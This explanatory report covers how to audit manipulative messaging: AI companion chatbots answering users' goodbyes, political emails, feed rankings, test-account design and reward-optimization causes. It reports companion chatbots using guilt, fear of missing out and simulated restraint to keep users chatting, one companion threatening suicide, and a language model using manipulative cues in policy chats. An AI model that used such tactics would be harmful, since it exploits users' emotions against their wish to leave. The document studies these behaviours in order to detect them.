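An auditor needs the company's cooperation to probe a policy with invented recipients. Without it, the auditor can sign up as a recipient, behave in a planned way and record what arrives, or ask volunteers for messages they have received. Researchers have used these methods on companion chatbots, political emails and social media feeds.

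### How companion apps answer a goodbye

AI companion apps offer chatbots that play the part of a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives their developers a reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. A goodbye makes the user's wish to leave explicit, so coders can recognize a reply that works against it.

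The team ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team coded only the chatbot's next reply. They used a new profile or a fresh conversation each time so that the app couldn't draw on earlier tests.

Two of the researchers read the replies, settled on six tactics and then each coded the replies separately. Their agreement was very high, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app (1 is perfect).

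| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). The abstract applies the figure to all 1,200 farewells, for which the rate would be 31%. The abstract also calls the farewells real, although a language model wrote the user's side of each conversation.

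With 200 conversations per app, chance could move PolyBuzz's rate by about 7 percentage points either way. Its lead over Talkie could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over Chai probably isn't. The average gives each app equal weight regardless of how many people use it, and covers only conversations that end with a goodbye. In the three sets of chatbot conversations that the team checked, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

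The team included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as a contrast because they expected it not to manipulate users. They found no manipulation in 200 conversations, which puts its true rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave without pressure. Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its model, instructions and audience, so the result doesn't establish that the profit motive explains their behaviour.

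On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users write many of the characters on such apps, so a possessive reply might come from a character's description rather than from the company's training. The audit still shows what a newcomer is likely to encounter.

### What the farewells did to people

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and sent a prepared goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative reply taken from the audit, and participants could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

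| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
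| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

The fear-of-missing-out reply produced the paper's "14x" increase in engagement. The ratio is large partly because people who got a neutral farewell rarely wrote again. In absolute terms, the reply gained about three more messages and 80 more seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

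Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The team read 250 conversations in which someone wrote again after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as if to avoid offending the chatbot. Training that rewards each further message would reward all of these replies.

Neglect, pressure to respond and restraint raised the intention to stop using the app. Premature exit and fear of missing out had no clear effect. A company that tracked how many customers left might therefore drop the harshest tactics and keep the one that prolonged conversations most. However, ratings of a fictional app are weak evidence about whether real users would leave.

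Later accounts add to the interpretation but don't change the audit's main result. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), an abstract for a talk on the same research, gives the share as over one-third and adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. In the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting manipulation that uses fear of missing out. The original ratings suggest a slightly different interpretation, because readers did rate the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but this didn't make them want to leave the app.

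The audit's conversations were also short. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. One companion had threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A test account that says goodbye after four exchanges would never reach that point. But the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study can show that such messages exist but not how common they are.

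### Emails from 3,000 political senders

A mailing list is easier to audit than a chatbot because anyone who joins it can keep everything it sends. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analysed more than 300,000 emails sent by over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle, looking for six tactics that senders use to get an email opened.

Three of these tactics deceive people through the email program. For instance, a campaign can fill in the "from" field so that its message looks like part of a conversation the recipient has already joined. The median active sender used such tactics 5% of the time. The other three, which include sensationalist clickbait, pressure people or exploit their curiosity without directly deceiving them. The median active sender used these 37% of the time.

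A median gives every sender equal weight, however much it sends. Suppose two small campaigns send 10 and 20 emails, 5% of them clickbait, and a large one sends 970, 60% of them clickbait. The median sender uses clickbait in 5% of its emails, but 58% of the emails in a subscriber's inbox contain it. An audit should report the median to describe senders and the share of all emails to describe what recipients experience.

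The team also found, by collecting emails from different places in the United States, that senders were refining these tactics through A/B tests. This is unusually good outside evidence of optimization, because most recipients can't compare their inbox with another. It doesn't show whether the tests made the emails more manipulative. To determine that, an auditor would need to know which version won each test and how often the senders used the tactics before testing.

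The researchers published the full collection, so other people can apply a different codebook to the same emails. The researchers measured tactics for getting emails opened, which may have little to do with guilt or shame in the text. Counting uses of guilt or shame would require new coding.

### Comparing two rankings for the same person

Anger in a person's social media feed could come from the ranking algorithm or from the accounts the person follows. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated these causes by collecting two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users at the same moment. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, ranked by predicted engagement. The other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all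 the tweets in random order.

If aᵢ is the average anger in person i's engagement feed and bᵢ is the average in the same person's chronological feed, the estimated effect is

(1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Someone who follows furious commentators will have high values for both, and subtracting one value from the other removes what the two share. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If ρ is the correlation between people's two values, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ times what it would be with two separate groups of n people. With a correlation of 0.8, a paired study needs a fifth as many people per feed.

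Milli and colleagues found that the engagement feed's tweets contained more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants said they wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. Longer use therefore didn't mean that people preferred the feed's political tweets.

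The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Choosing messages by what recipients say they want can therefore remove those that hurt them while leaving in content that is hostile to others.

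The comparison measures the algorithm's effect only relative to the chronological feed. That feed was limited to accounts that people followed, so the two feeds could differ both in which tweets were eligible and in how Twitter ranked them. The algorithm may also have influenced whom people followed. Because the study was a snapshot, it couldn't measure how months of angrier tweets affect people.

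Researchers can measure longer-term effects by changing the feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned people to their usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from reliable sources.

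Hostility between political sides fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternatives. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and the other side shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences.

The reduction in hostility was significant only at the 5% level and was one of ten planned outcomes, so it isn't strong evidence on its own. It is more believable because all five alternatives changed hostility in the same direction. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving hostile political posts down on X for ten days produced a similar change of 2.1 points. But in a 2026 study they cite by Gauthier and colleagues, switching X users between the algorithmic and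 chronological feeds had no effect on this kind of hostility, so the result depends on which two rankings a study compares.

Auditors of messages can use this design if they find a second ranking to compare with the app's. Few apps offer a chronological version of their notifications, but many list recent events inside the app, such as friends' workouts, new posts and approaching deadlines. If a volunteer's list for the week has 40 events and the app sent notifications about six of them, the auditor can compare those six with the six most recent. If the app's six mention friends who are ahead of the volunteer far more often than the most recent six do, the app is selecting such events. This comparison tests the app's choice of events but not its wording, because the list usually doesn't include the other notifications the app could have written.

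Auditors can also ask volunteers, as Milli and colleagues did, whether they want more messages like each one they received. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) arranged tweets from 141 people's own Twitter feeds into pairs of unlabelled feeds, placed left and right at random, and asked each person which feed was ranked by a particular value. An auditor could similarly show volunteers two unlabelled weeks of messages and ask which week put more pressure on them.

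### Designing the test accounts

For a new audit, the auditor should first choose the moment to test, such as a goodbye, a broken streak, three ignored messages or an attempt to cancel. The script should specify what each account does before and after that moment, including when it opens the app and which messages it ignores. The auditor should fix the number of accounts and the codebook before collecting anything.

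*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is a good model. The team audited five companion apps in November 2025, using factory-reset phones and accounts that nobody could trace to the researchers. One person followed a fixed script on each app, first as a new user, then while exploring the free features, and finally as a subscriber. The team recorded any notifications after 4 and 25 hours away from the app, then reopened it and sent a message.

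Rauh and colleagues also told the chatbots that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika and Linky expressed concern and asked for a reason. The researchers sent too few of these messages to estimate a rate, but Replika's reply fits the pattern De Freitas and colleagues found with a different method.

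The auditor should give each sender its own email address. The Markup (2020) gave each political group and campaign a different version of one Gmail address by adding a tag before the @ sign. The tag identifies the source even when a campaign sends from several domains, and it shows when one sender passes an address to another. Separate addresses are safer, since a sender can strip the tag. The auditor should also check every folder, because a missing email may be in spam.

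An email provider may also treat accounts differently depending on how they are used. A US Federal Election Commission (FEC) document describes a North Carolina State University study that used 102 purpose-made accounts to look for political bias in spam filters. The researchers also examined whether reading emails changed the filtering. If it does, an auditor who opens messages in some accounts but not others could mistake a change in the filter for a change in the sender's policy.

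New accounts show how a company treats newcomers, but to see what it sends to someone with a 300-day streak, an auditor would have to keep an account active for 300 days. Volunteers are usually the better source for long histories, as they were for Chen and Hiniker. App-store reviews offer an easier check. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 of them and found that differences between the apps roughly matched what they had seen in their own tests.

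### Matched pairs and repeated runs

Rauh and colleagues registered on Linky as a man interested in women and found a great deal of sexualized content, some of it before they had stated a preference. Because they tested only one user profile, they couldn't tell how much of this content depended on the profile. To find out, an auditor needs pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect. This is the same comparison as in the recipient probe, except that the auditor sees only the messages sent, not the probabilities behind them.

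Take the invented fitness app. The auditor opens 80 accounts in 40 pairs, and all of them log the same workouts for two weeks. A coin toss then decides which account in each pair stops. Over the next month, social pressure appears on average in 68% of messages to the accounts that stopped and 33% of messages to those that continued. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the average gap is

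30 / √40 ≈ 4.7 percentage points.

The 35-point gap is more than seven times that, so chance can't explain it. The accounts that stopped the workouts were chosen by coin flip, so stopping caused the difference. It's still unclear whether the app reacted through a learned policy, an eligibility rule or an employee's decision to target lapsed users.

The calculation uses the number of pairs rather than the number of messages because messages to the same account tend to be alike. If each account gets m messages and the correlation between them is r, the effective number of independent messages is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. At a correlation of 0.3, 800 messages to 40 accounts (20 each) provide only as much information as about 119 independent messages. Adding accounts therefore helps much more than watching the same accounts for longer.

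Some pairs should behave identically throughout. Companies constantly run their own tests, which may give two identical accounts different messages. If identical pairs typically differ by 15 points, a 15-point difference within one treated pair is little evidence that the treatment had an effect. Both accounts in a pair should also run at the same time and in the same region.

Repeating the whole audit after a few weeks shows whether a result lasts. Rauh and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot because companion apps often change their features and models, and popular ones sometimes shut down.

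### Storing the evidence

A company may dispute a finding or change its messages soon after publication, so the auditor should keep the original file or an uncropped screenshot of every message, along with the time, the account, the app version and the step of the script. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, lets others check that the evidence is intact if someone independent holds a dated copy of the hashes.

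The log should also include failed runs, periods when no message arrived and accounts that the company closed. Otherwise, an auditor could unknowingly report only the accounts that behaved as expected.

Collecting evidence can change what the system sends next. Many marketing emails contain a tiny image that tells the sender when someone opens the message. If the auditor opens an email to take a screenshot, the system may record a success and send more like it. Tapping a notification can have the same effect. The auditor should save emails with images blocked and open only those specified in the script.

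Having two coders per app helps auditors find tactics as well as check agreement. Rauh and colleagues had two people examine each app independently, so that they would miss less, and then compare notes. The two disagreed on 6% of the annotations on average, but on 12% in the category for patterns that didn't fit their template.

### Terms of service and ethics

Many services' terms forbid false identities or automated use. Breaking these terms can get accounts closed and may bring legal trouble in some countries, so the auditor should take legal advice before starting. Collecting messages from volunteers usually avoids the need for false accounts, but their chats may include private details about people who never agreed to take part.

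Test accounts can affect other people. Linky lets users message one another as well as AI characters, and Rauh and colleagues often couldn't tell which had written to them. An auditor should not draw real people into a scripted relationship or send invented emergencies to services that employees monitor. Using few accounts also limits how much false behaviour the company's policy learns from.

Sending manipulative messages to research participants needs even more care. After one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, a participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot reminded them of a former partner who had threatened suicide. An ethics board had approved the research, and apps already send the replies it used. Even so, researchers who repeat such tests should warn participants that a chatbot may say upsetting things, and explain the purpose afterwards.

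### Language-model agents as auditors

Following a script on hundreds of sites is slow, so auditors may want a language-model agent to follow it for them. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested one on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agent, which used GPT-5, had to find out how a Californian could request their own data and note any dark patterns along the way. People had already examined 100 of the sites for comparison.

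With only definitions of the patterns, the agent correctly judged whether a pattern was present 71% of the time. Telling it to act as a regulatory auditor led it to find more patterns but also raise more false alarms. Worked examples helped most, and with step-by-step reasoning added, accuracy reached 86.7%. In that setup, 88.0% of its flags were correct, and it found 74.4% of the real patterns. Most of the examples came from the same 100 sites, with identifying details removed, so the agent may do somewhat worse elsewhere.

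The agent was best at patterns visible on a single page. It found every case of distracting visual design and 91% of unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of hidden information, which it often had to open menus or follow several links to find. A message series that becomes harsher over two weeks is also spread over many observations. Sun and colleagues didn't test messages, but their results suggest that an auditor should check an agent on known cases of escalation before relying on it.

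These figures cover only the sites where the agent finished its task. It reported finishing on 95% of the first 100 sites and 89% of the other 356, but when the team checked, it found the rates were 87% and 79%. If unfinished sites have as many dark patterns as the rest, the agent would find about 65% of all patterns in the first group (0.87 × 0.744) and 59% in the second.

Newer models may read pages better, but security checks meant to block bots caused about a quarter of the failures. Sun and colleagues chose not to disguise the agent to get past these checks. They also stopped before submitting any requests, to avoid burdening the companies.

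People find the judgements difficult too. The two human coders began with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which rose to 0.74 after they discussed their disagreements. When the agent correctly identified a pattern, its explanation cited the right evidence 98.5% of the time, so a person could check its flags quickly. The agent is therefore most useful for collecting evidence and suggesting cases for people to confirm.

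### Why a message was sent

All of these audits are much better at showing what a system sends than why it sends it. When a companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you", the phrase may come from the developer's instructions, a user's description of the character, fiction in the model's original training data, or training that rewarded longer conversations. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle which.

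The mix of tactics in their audit weakly suggests that training to elicit further messages did not shape the replies. Fear of missing out worked far better than the other tactics in the experiment, so such training should have made it common. It appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, while premature exit appeared in 34%. The evidence is weak because the experiment tested one wording of each tactic on people who had only just started using the chatbot. Training for some other goal, such as getting users to return the next day, could have produced a different mix.

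Regulators such as the European Commission, which issued a preliminary finding on Meta's addictive design in July 2026, can ask for the records that would settle the matter. An outside auditor can help by showing when the messages changed. If the share of goodbyes that get a pleading reply rises from 10% to 40% between two weekly runs of the same script, anyone who later gets access will know which model versions, prompts and training records to request first.

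## Showing that optimization caused the tactic and that recipients lose by it

An auditor with the company's records can go beyond showing that messages changed and investigate whether training on responses caused the tactic and whether recipients are worse off because of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a tactic that training produced can be harmless, and a manager can be the source of a harmful one.

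### Rival explanations for a rise in pressure

Suppose the fitness app's pressing messages have become more common over a year. Training on opens is one possible explanation. The others each have a comparison that tests them:

| Rival explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Writers added pressing templates | Run the current policy on the old, fixed pool of templates |
| The language model already wrote this way | Give the same prompts to a copy saved before training on responses |
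| The audience changed | Keep an older, frozen policy running for a random holdout |
| A manager asked for it | Remove the instruction or rule and run the system again |

The holdout works because both policies serve the same kinds of people in the same weeks. Suppose the frozen policy uses pressure in 70% of messages to lapsed users and 30% of messages to active users, and lapsed users' share of traffic rises from 40% to 60% in January. The share of the frozen policy's messages that use pressure then rises from 46% to 54%, although nobody has retrained it. If the live policy reaches 60%, 8 points of the rise come from the change in audience and 6 from later changes to the policy.

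After ruling out these explanations, the auditor still has to test whether the reward is responsible. To do this, the auditor trains new copies of the policy on the same message pool and the same randomly chosen sends, changing only the reward. Some copies learn from opens, some from completed workouts minus a penalty for unsubscribes, and some from opens shuffled among the messages. Each version needs several runs because a template can come out ahead by chance. If pressure makes up 44–48% of sends in every run with real opens and 18–22% in the shuffled runs, people's responses caused the rise. The workout runs show whether a different goal would have prevented the rise.

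### Separating the pool from the policy's choices

In a variant of the fitness-app example, writers replace one of the eight neutral templates with a pressing one, bringing the number of pressing templates to three. Pressing templates rise from 20% to 30% of the pool, and from 20% to 46% of sends. If the policy picked from the new pool with equal chances, 30% of sends would be pressing, so the change in the pool explains 10 points of the rise in sends and the policy's selection explains the other 16.

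A different question gives a different split. The policy reaches 46% if it sends each pressing template twice as often as each neutral one:

(3 × 2) / (3 × 2 + 7 × 1) = 6/13 ≈ 46%.

With the same preference and the old pool, it would reach (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 8 × 1), or 33%. So training would have added 13 points even if the writers had changed nothing, and their new template added another 13. The 16-point figure measures how far the policy now departs from random choice, while the 33% is an estimate of what would have happened without the new template. An auditor who can run the policy on the old pool doesn't have to assume the two-to-one preference.

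Writers also look at results and write more of whatever wins. Suppose they rebuild the pool every quarter to match what the policy sent in the previous one, and the policy keeps its two-to-one preference:

| Quarter | Pressing share of the pool | Pressing share of sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |

By the fourth quarter, the simple split attributes 47 points of the 60-point rise to the template pool and 13 to the policy. But the writers added those templates because the policy's results favoured them. Dated briefs and performance reports can show whether writers were copying templates that had performed well. A company can also hide results from half of its writers for a quarter, then compare what the two halves write.

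Meta's ad-writing tool mixes human and algorithmic choice in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues describe a model trained on clicks from tests that advertisers had run on their own wording. Advertisers can use its suggestions, edit them or write something new after reading them, and Meta's delivery system then shows the variants that perform best. If ads became pushier, an auditor could not tell from the finished texts alone whether the model or the advertisers had started it.

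### What the language model did before training

A language model may use guilt or fear before anyone trains it on recipients' responses. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy with people while pursuing a hidden goal of changing their views. They instructed it not to deceive anyone, but 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, including guilt, fear, social pressure and false urgency. When they instructed it to use such cues, the rate was 30.3%. Nobody had trained the model on these participants' reactions. If an auditor finds guilt in 9% of a company's machine-written reminders, the model might have produced just as much before the company trained it on response rates.

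Instructions can have a large effect on a model's language even when they don't mention manipulation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models described sponsored and unsponsored books similarly until the prompt gave them a persuasive goal. They then used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found persuasive techniques throughout everyday conversations in which nobody had asked the models to persuade, but a message can contain such techniques without being persuasive or exploitative.

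Training on old marketing copy is another possible cause. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small Qwen model on harmless persuasive texts made it attempt persuasion more often on most kinds of topic, including harmful ones. A company that fine-tunes a model on its most-opened messages is both training it on persuasive text and selecting for responses. To separate the two effects, the auditor can train a second copy on past messages picked at random from the same campaigns, and attribute only the difference between the copies' behavior to selection for responses.

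Comparisons of models before and after training have given mixed results. In El and Zou's Qwen model, populist rhetoric was already at nearly nine tenths of its final rate before the training. Williams and colleagues' starting model showed almost no problems, apart from some of its advice on risky actions, and most of the harmful behaviour appeared during training. In their political conversations, however, excessive agreement with users was already common, and training increased it.

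Instructions and training can also strengthen each other's effects. Suppose guilt appears in 4% of the original model's reminders, 10% when the prompt asks for urgency, 9% after training without that request, and 25% with both. The request alone adds 6 points and training alone adds 5, so the other 10 points of the 21-point rise require both. An auditor who only deleted the request from the live system would see the rate fall by 16 points and attribute about three quarters of the rise to the manager's request.

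### Why a response is not evidence of benefit

A person's choice to open a message or make a payment doesn't prove that the message helped them, though a company may treat it as proof. A shaming message can prompt a response by making it more unpleasant to do nothing. Suppose that ignoring the fitness app's message causes shame the person would pay $3 to avoid, and that responding removes the shame. Without a message, the person would have forgotten about the workout and felt fine.

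Someone for whom the workout is worth $2 responds and is $2 better off. Someone for whom it is worth −$1, perhaps because they are tired, also responds, since losing $1 is better than feeling $3 worth of shame. Someone for whom it is worth −$5 ignores the message and bears the $3 worth of shame. The log records two successes and one failure, but only one of the three people benefits.

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) uses an example from Koszegi and Rabin to show why further choices may not reveal the loss. Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She splits it equally because she would feel responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she wishes someone else would give her all of it. Offering her a way out of the decision doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for taking that way out. Similarly, a donor who would feel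 guilty about leaving a charity's mailing list may stay on it while hoping the emails stop.

### Measuring what recipients lose

No single measure captures the whole loss, so an auditor should use several:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubscribes and muted notifications | Messages that people took steps to stop | People who put up with the messages or feel guilty about leaving |
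| Complaints | What people objected to, in their own words | Most annoyed people, who never write |
| Retention months later | Whether pressure wears people out | People who stay because of the pressure |
| Regret surveys | Whether people who responded wish they hadn't | People who have left or don't answer surveys |
| Endorsement after disclosure | Whether people accept the message once they know how the policy chose it | Whether the explanation itself changed their opinion |

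All five need a comparison with people whom the company randomly assigned to gentler messages, preferably for months.

In the fitness app, pressing messages rose from 20% to 46% of sends, an increase of 260,000 per million sends. Recipients open them 0.6 percentage points more often than neutral messages. Suppose a randomized comparison also finds that recipients unsubscribe after 0.25% of pressing messages and 0.10% of neutral ones. The extra pressing messages then lead to 1,560 more openings and 390 more unsubscribes than neutral messages would have. The policy's own selection accounts for 16 of the 26 points of the rise, and so for 960 of those openings and 240 of those unsubscribes.

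The app has gained four openings for each subscriber it lost. A typical user who gets ten reminders a month and opens 5% of them provides one opening every two months. If the people who left had stayed and behaved like typical users, the lost openings would cancel the gain after eight months. They would probably have opened fewer messages, so the gain would last longer, but a reward measured over two hours never includes these lost openings.

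Even a polite reminder can drive away more people than it persuades. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports an experiment in which a Danish charity emailed 17,391 past donors and sent half of them a reminder a week later. The reminder raised the share who gave from 0.35% to 0.53% (16 more donors) and the share who unsubscribed from 2.1% to 3.7% (132 more people). The increase in unsubscribing was highly significant, while the increase in giving was significant only at the 10% level.

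Damgaard and Gravert then used a model of people's decisions to estimate that each reminder cost a non-donor about $2.35 in annoyance, guilt and time. The charity gained about $0.18 per person reminded, after allowing for lost future donations. The $2.35 depends on strong assumptions, including that people correctly anticipate future emails when they decide whether to unsubscribe. Bernheim and colleagues found that valuing a request by what people do to avoid it can give the wrong answer. In their experiment, this method usually understated the benefit of being able to share. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the effect on unsubscribes than about the dollar figure.

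People often leave too rarely for a short test to detect a change in the rate. In the Twitter trial by O'Brien and colleagues, the version that sent the most notifications sent 25% more than the existing system. Daily active users rose by 0.5% and the open rate fell by 16%. The number of people with notifications switched on fell by 0.08%, a change the team couldn't distinguish from chance after 33 days. For the fitness app, detecting a rise in unsubscribes from 0.10% to 0.12% at three standard errors would take about 494,000 sends of each kind of message. A company that reports "no significant effect on unsubscribes" should also report how large an effect its test could have detected.

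Surveys can reach people who were upset but stayed. They should ask about particular feelings as well as overall satisfaction, because Bernheim and colleagues found that happiness and satisfaction ratings didn't fully capture what people cared about when choosing. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared human and AI contact among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Human contact produced more empathy but also a stronger feeling of stigma. Trust didn't differ, so a survey that asked only about trust would have missed the stigma.

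To measure endorsement, the auditor can show people a pressing message they received, ask whether they approve of it, explain how the policy chose it, and ask again. For example, the auditor might explain that the policy sent the message because people who had stopped exercising tended to respond to it. Some people will dislike any automated choice, so a comparison group should get the same kind of explanation for a neutral message. If approval falls from 60% to 35% for the pressing message and from 65% to 55% for the neutral one, 15 points of the 25-point fall are specific to the pressing message.

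An average change in behaviour can hide losses to some recipients. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average isn't enough to judge a nudge (a small prompt that leaves people's options open), because the nudge's effect on the spread of people's mistakes also matters. For example, a reminder might push injured runners to train more but have no effect on inactive users, so the average number of workouts would rise although nobody had benefited.

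The selection share of a tactic can't replace these measures. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the wrong done by trying to bypass someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which depends on what the person then believes or does. In their public-policy chats, both versions of the model influenced people more than information cards did. The version told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other but wasn't significantly more effective. Auditors can object to such cues as a process harm, but they need separate evidence to say that the cues changed outcomes.

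### Fast rewards and slow outcomes

Many of these losses appear weeks after the policy has recorded its reward. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues set out a protocol for contextual bandits whose real goal takes that long to measure. It has five checks:

1. Do the messages that do well on the fast reward also do well on the slow outcome?
2. Does the task need a contextual bandit, or would one fixed message do as well?
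3. Can the bandit learn from the reward, and how quickly?
4. Are the estimates' margins of error correct?
5. How long must the team wait for a reliable result?

The first check has to compare messages, because comparing people who open a message with people who don't can give the opposite answer. Suppose 5.0% of the fitness app's users open a neutral reminder and 60% of those complete a workout, while 5.6% open a pressing one and 50% of those do. If almost nobody works out without opening the app, opening predicts working out for both messages. But the neutral reminder produces a workout 3.0% of the time and the pressing one 2.8%, so a policy trained on opens would favour the message that produces fewer workouts.

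Lee and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the worst messages got the largest boost on the fast reward. Across people, the fast reward and the real outcome had a correlation of 0.77, but the order of the messages by reward was the exact reverse of their order by outcome. A policy that maximized the fast reward did 50% worse on the real outcome than choosing messages at random.

The online marketplace's same-day signal favoured the push messages that converted worst, but it reversed when Lee and colleagues measured it over a longer window. In a later test with five messages, they compared rewards on a randomly assigned tenth of the traffic. A one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked from the middle to the bottom after 25 days.

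That later test produced no overall business gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages performing almost equally among the users who produced most conversions, which also makes the 25-day ranking uncertain. They did not randomly assign users to policies trained on different rewards, but they name that as the next experiment. It would let an auditor test directly whether the fast reward caused the policy's choices. Passing the five checks only justifies a live test, and even if that test raised conversions, it would show a benefit to the business, not necessarily to recipients.

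Companies have practical reasons to use fast rewards. In one of the simulations, two rewards favoured the same message, but the bandit observed one after every send and the other after only a tenth of sends. It learned much faster from the more frequent reward. In another, a bandit that waited 14 days for each reward had not settled on a policy after 60 days.

Some companies also use what people do after they click. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a push-notification system that learns from how people watch videos after tapping a notification. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest method that rewards deeper sessions and accounts for negative behaviour that predicts poor long-term outcomes. Such rewards can discourage messages that disappoint people once they click, but someone who returns every evening for fear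 of losing a streak would still count as a success.

### When pressure serves people's own aims

A company may reply that pressure helps people do what they already want to do. Many people intend to vote, exercise or repay a loan on time and then don't. Social pressure raised turnout in Michigan, and a mild version reduced late payment in Colombia. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) provides some support for this defence. It found that reports comparing a household's energy use with that of other households increased social welfare, even after counting the costs to recipients. Evaluations that ignored those costs might overstate the gains by $620 million.

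One reply to this defence is to ask whether the recipient gave *consent*. People surveyed by Bernheim and colleagues expected to benefit more from measures such as regular reminders about important decisions and larger penalties for early withdrawals from retirement savings if they could choose whether to take part. Someone who switches on the fitness app's "tough coach" has made that choice, but someone who only allowed notifications has not agreed to be shamed. Consent also has to be easy to withdraw, because otherwise it is weak evidence of what the person wants now.

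Another reply is that a pressing message should be compared with the best gentle one, not with silence, so pressure accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the fitness app's openings, not the full 5.6%. Sometimes a sender can reduce the burden without visibly reducing responses. In a second experiment, Damgaard and Gravert told some donors that they would get only one email in the next three months. Unsubscribes fell from 0.49% to 0.30%, and the share who gave was 0.67%, compared with 0.65% among donors who expected monthly emails.

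It also matters who is harmed and who benefits. The fitness app sends about 167 extra pressing messages for each extra opening. If each message causes its reader one cent's worth of distress, an extra opening must be worth more than $1.67 to recipients for them to gain as a group. Even then, the person who gains may not be the one who was hurt. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) found that public recognition motivated exercise and charitable behaviour, but that high performers gained significantly while low performers lost significantly. With debt and voting, much of the benefit may go to someone other than the recipient. A borrower who pays under pressure might avoid a late fee or might fall behind on rent, and the lender's log records a success in either case.

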